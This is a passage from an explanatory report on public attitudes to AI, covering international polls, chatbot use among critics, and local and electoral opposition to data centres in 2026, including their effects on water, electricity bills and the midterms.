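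The effect of media coverage is also conjecture, because the pollsters did not compare people's opinions with what they had read or watched. The United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom share a language and much of their news, and people in all four were more worried than those in the typical country. But Italians, Brazilians and Greeks, who mostly get their news in other languages, were about as worried as Americans.

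### American opinion and the history of technology

Many claims that AI is unusually disliked rely on American polls. They may be true of the United States and a few similarly worried countries, but not of South Korea, where more people were excited about AI than concerned. The historical record has a similar bias, because most well-documented cases of resistance to earlier technologies come from Britain, the United States and western Europe. Opinion of genetically modified soya also differed between countries, so a single country would have been a poor guide to it.

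A low level of hostility to AI in a country does not show that people there have received it as warmly as earlier inventions. If South Koreans were much more enthusiastic about the internet in the 1990s than they are about AI now, AI would be unusually unpopular by South Korean standards. Comparing attitudes to the two technologies would require polls from the same country, with similar questions, taken when each technology was new.

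The comparison between countries also weakens explanations that should apply everywhere. People around the world hear about American executives' warnings about AI, and chatbots make mistakes in every country. The warnings and mistakes may help explain why no country in Pew's 2025 survey had more than three in ten people who were mainly excited about AI, but they can't by themselves explain why Americans were three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned.

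## What do people who dislike AI do about it?

Many people who dislike AI use it anyway. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The true rise may be larger, because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which counts anyone who tried one once. In a SurveyMonkey tracking survey, the share of Americans using AI at least weekly rose from 26% to 33% between early 2025 and early 2026, while the share concerned about it rose from 28% to 31%.

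This would be easy to explain if the users and the critics were different people. Figures from Gottfried and colleagues show that they overlap.

| Americans, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society | Expect AI to benefit society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |

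Young adults are as likely to use chatbots as people with high incomes, but they are much more negative about AI than that group. At least 14% of under-30s must both use chatbots and expect AI to harm society, and the real figure is probably much higher. Women are more negative about AI than men, but the 11-point gap in chatbot use between them in 2024 had closed by 2026.

On average, users like AI better than non-users do. In the Annenberg surveys, heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country. Chatbot use rose 16 points after 2024. If all the new users had come to think like heavy users, the national share expecting a negative effect would have fallen by about four points. The polls show no such fall, so either many new users kept their doubts or other people became more critical.

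The simplest explanation for why people use AI despite disliking it is that they find it useful. Pressure at work may also play a part. *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers, in which nearly half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, up from 21% in 2023. The figures don't show how many had a choice. But people use AI at least as much in their own time. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 67% of men and 58% of women used it for personal purposes in November 2025, compared with 61% and 49% at work.

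Giving up AI also does little about other people's use of it, which many object to more than their own. Someone who deletes a chatbot loses its help with letters and spreadsheets, but employers still automate jobs and criminals still clone voices. Similarly, a driver who gives up their car because they dislike traffic loses the use of the car but barely reduces the traffic.

Avoiding chatbots is not usually a protest either. Most non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using them, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

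Groups of workers have had more success than individuals in setting limits on AI. In 2023 Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under their new contract, studios can't make writers use it, but writers may choose to if the studio agrees. Like the Nottingham knitters, they were bargaining over how employers could use a machine.

### Why residents oppose data centres

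Opponents of AI have more influence over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it, because developers usually need permission to build them. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. In ABC News' October poll, about two thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them nearby. So most people who oppose a data centre nearby would also oppose one elsewhere in the country.

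Opposition to new data centres also extends beyond people who dislike AI. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, so the opponents must include a minimum of close to one in ten Americans who don't hold that view.

Opponents of data centers commonly complain about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a report by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition. Fortune (2026) adds air quality. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of respondents to a Gallup poll, presumably 72% of those opposed, gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons for their opposition.

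Residents are right that data centres provide few permanent jobs. In 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that a typical one employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it was running. But some counties earn a large part of their tax revenue from data centres, which is the main reason officials want them.

The complaint about water is much stronger in some places than others. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, or roughly 0.1% of what public water systems withdraw. The power stations supplying them used about 12 times as much. But in 2021, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. The city went to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures, but later gave up.

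Electricity use is a larger national issue. The laboratory estimated that data centres, including those not used for AI, used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The effect on the climate depends on how utilities generate the extra power. Park found that the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the environment rose sharply in 2026, so this worry is spreading beyond the towns where developers want to build.

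### Do data centres raise household bills?

Fortune quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who said the cost of improving the grid does not fall on the developer but "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Whether she is right depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on who pays for new equipment.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for its power stations and lines, and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of those costs. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility can supply them with its existing equipment, the figure falls to 8.3 cents and households save money. If the utility instead has to spend an extra $300 million a year on new equipment, the figure rises to 10.8 cents and households pay more.

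Until recently, rising demand for electricity seems to have limited price rises more often than it added to them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises. Ageing lines, storms, wildfires and the price of gas did more to push up bills.

The second outcome is more likely where spare capacity has run out. PJM runs the grid in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025, which totalled $14.7 billion. Customers across the region share that cost, so people in a town that blocks a data centre may still help pay for the capacity needed by one two states away.

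Virginia's audit commission found that data centres were covering their share of costs in 2024, but estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. States can reduce this risk by changing what data centres pay. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule for the utility AEP Ohio that makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the proposed data centres were never firm plans.

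### How residents stop a project

A data center developer usually needs suitably zoned land, a large supply of electricity and sometimes water. Local officials decide on some of these in public, and opponents pack the hearings, collect signatures, sue, or campaign against the officials at the next election.

A dispute in Tucson, Arizona, shows the limits of a local victory. In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County voted to sell and rezone 290 acres of desert for a data centre called Project Blue. Officials had signed agreements not to name the company that would use the centre, but local reporters found a county memo that pointed to Amazon. The site needed city water, so Tucson would have had to annex it. Hundreds of residents came to public meetings to object to the secrecy and to the amount of water and power the centre would use. In August the city council voted unanimously against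 annexation.

In response to the residents' opposition, the developer of Project Blue then proposed a cooling system that needed much less water, which let the project go ahead outside the city. In December state regulators approved an agreement to supply its electricity.

Other campaigns do end projects. Community opposition stopped 16 data centres between July and September 2026, according to a count by the climate company Relae reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally rejected seven and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

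Residents are also objecting earlier. Data Center Watch described opposition to a $3 billion project in Appomattox County, Virginia, that began before the permitting stage. Many governments have adopted moratoriums, which pause all new data centres while officials write rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to adopt one. New York introduced the first statewide pause, for the largest data centres. Some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

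### How many projects have they stopped?

Three organisations keep counts, and they measure different things.

| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
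| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last comes from Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which reports data from Heatmap's own research service.

Heatmap attributes about $130 billion of its total to the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months. It thinks even this is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Although the amounts differ, both sources show cancellations rising. Relae counted 16, up from seven a year earlier, an increase also reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Heatmap found that more investment was cancelled in that quarter than in all of 2025.

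These sums are not losses to AI companies. Developers can announce projects they never finance, or take a rejected project to another county. Some of the cancelled data centres might have failed for lack of power or customers. The $260 billion also can't be compared directly with the more than $800 billion that technology companies were expected to spend on AI and data centres in 2026, because spending on a large project is spread over years.

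A few opponents of AI have turned to violence, but most have worked through councils, courts and elections. Data Center Watch knew of 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, although some of that increase may come from looking harder for them. Heatmap found that about half of the data center projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Investors have noticed, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint".

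### Support for slowing AI down

CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop. In the AP-NORC poll that month, eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported these aims, and the parties also agreed about promoting innovation. They differed more on limiting environmental damage and competing with other countries.

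People can call everything on such a list a priority because they don't have to give anything up. But when Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed Americans about a trade-off in 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is strong evidence that the support is sincere, but it doesn't show how much the issue matters to people when they vote.

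Voters in the poll for Alex Bores's organisation ranked AI last of 13 issues. Politicians risk little by ignoring these voters' views on AI unless it becomes part of an issue the voters care about more. Data centres can connect AI to the cost of living, which ranks near the top of most lists of voters' concerns.

### The November 2026 elections

Opponents of data centres had their clearest successes in local referendums. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reported soon after the vote that 40 of 41 measures to limit data centres had passed. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, later counted 44 of 47, with 77% of voters in favour of restrictions. Ohio had 21 of the measures.

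Those margins are large, but fewer than 266,000 people voted on the measures, an average of about 5,700 per measure. By comparison, more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterm elections. The referendums were also likely to be held in places where people had already organised against data centres, so the 77% can't be treated as a national figure.

Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats whose platforms included a hard line on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom Andrews's advertisements called "Data Center Darline". Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry's political groups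 and donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that most of the Republicans these groups supported also lost.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records that favoured the AI industry, as did two of the five defeated Republican senators. This doesn't show that AI cost them their seats, because Republicans in Congress are generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats are. An election that goes badly for Republicans will therefore remove many of the industry's supporters, whatever voters think of AI. A better test would compare the losers with Republicans in similar seats who had been more sceptical.

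*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. But Trump's popularity, the cost of living and corruption were also major issues. Planetizen, a planning news site, reported that data centres had a mixed effect on the vote in rural counties. Anger about data centres probably helped some candidates, particularly those who could connect it to electricity bills, but nobody has shown that it decided a national race.

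The results may still change policy, because politicians respond to what they think won an election. Later in November, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

### Nuclear plants and data centres

Campaigns against data centres resemble those against nuclear power, in which people turned a general fear of radiation into opposition to particular plants. A person in Ohio can vote on a nearby data centre but not on whether companies develop more powerful AI. Nuclear power faced moratoriums too, such as California's 1976 ban on new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste.

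Protest was only one reason American utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactor orders, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than the utilities expected, while interest rates and building costs had risen. Opponents also caused delays, which are expensive for a company that has borrowed billions. A fall in demand for AI could likewise end many projects that residents are now fighting.

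But stopping a reactor removed the danger its neighbours feared most, an accident at that site. Stopping a data centre prevents its noise and local water use, but not the job losses or AI-assisted crime that people fear, because the AI can run on computers hundreds of miles away. Local campaigns can affect those harms only if they block enough data centres to make computing power scarcer or more expensive everywhere.
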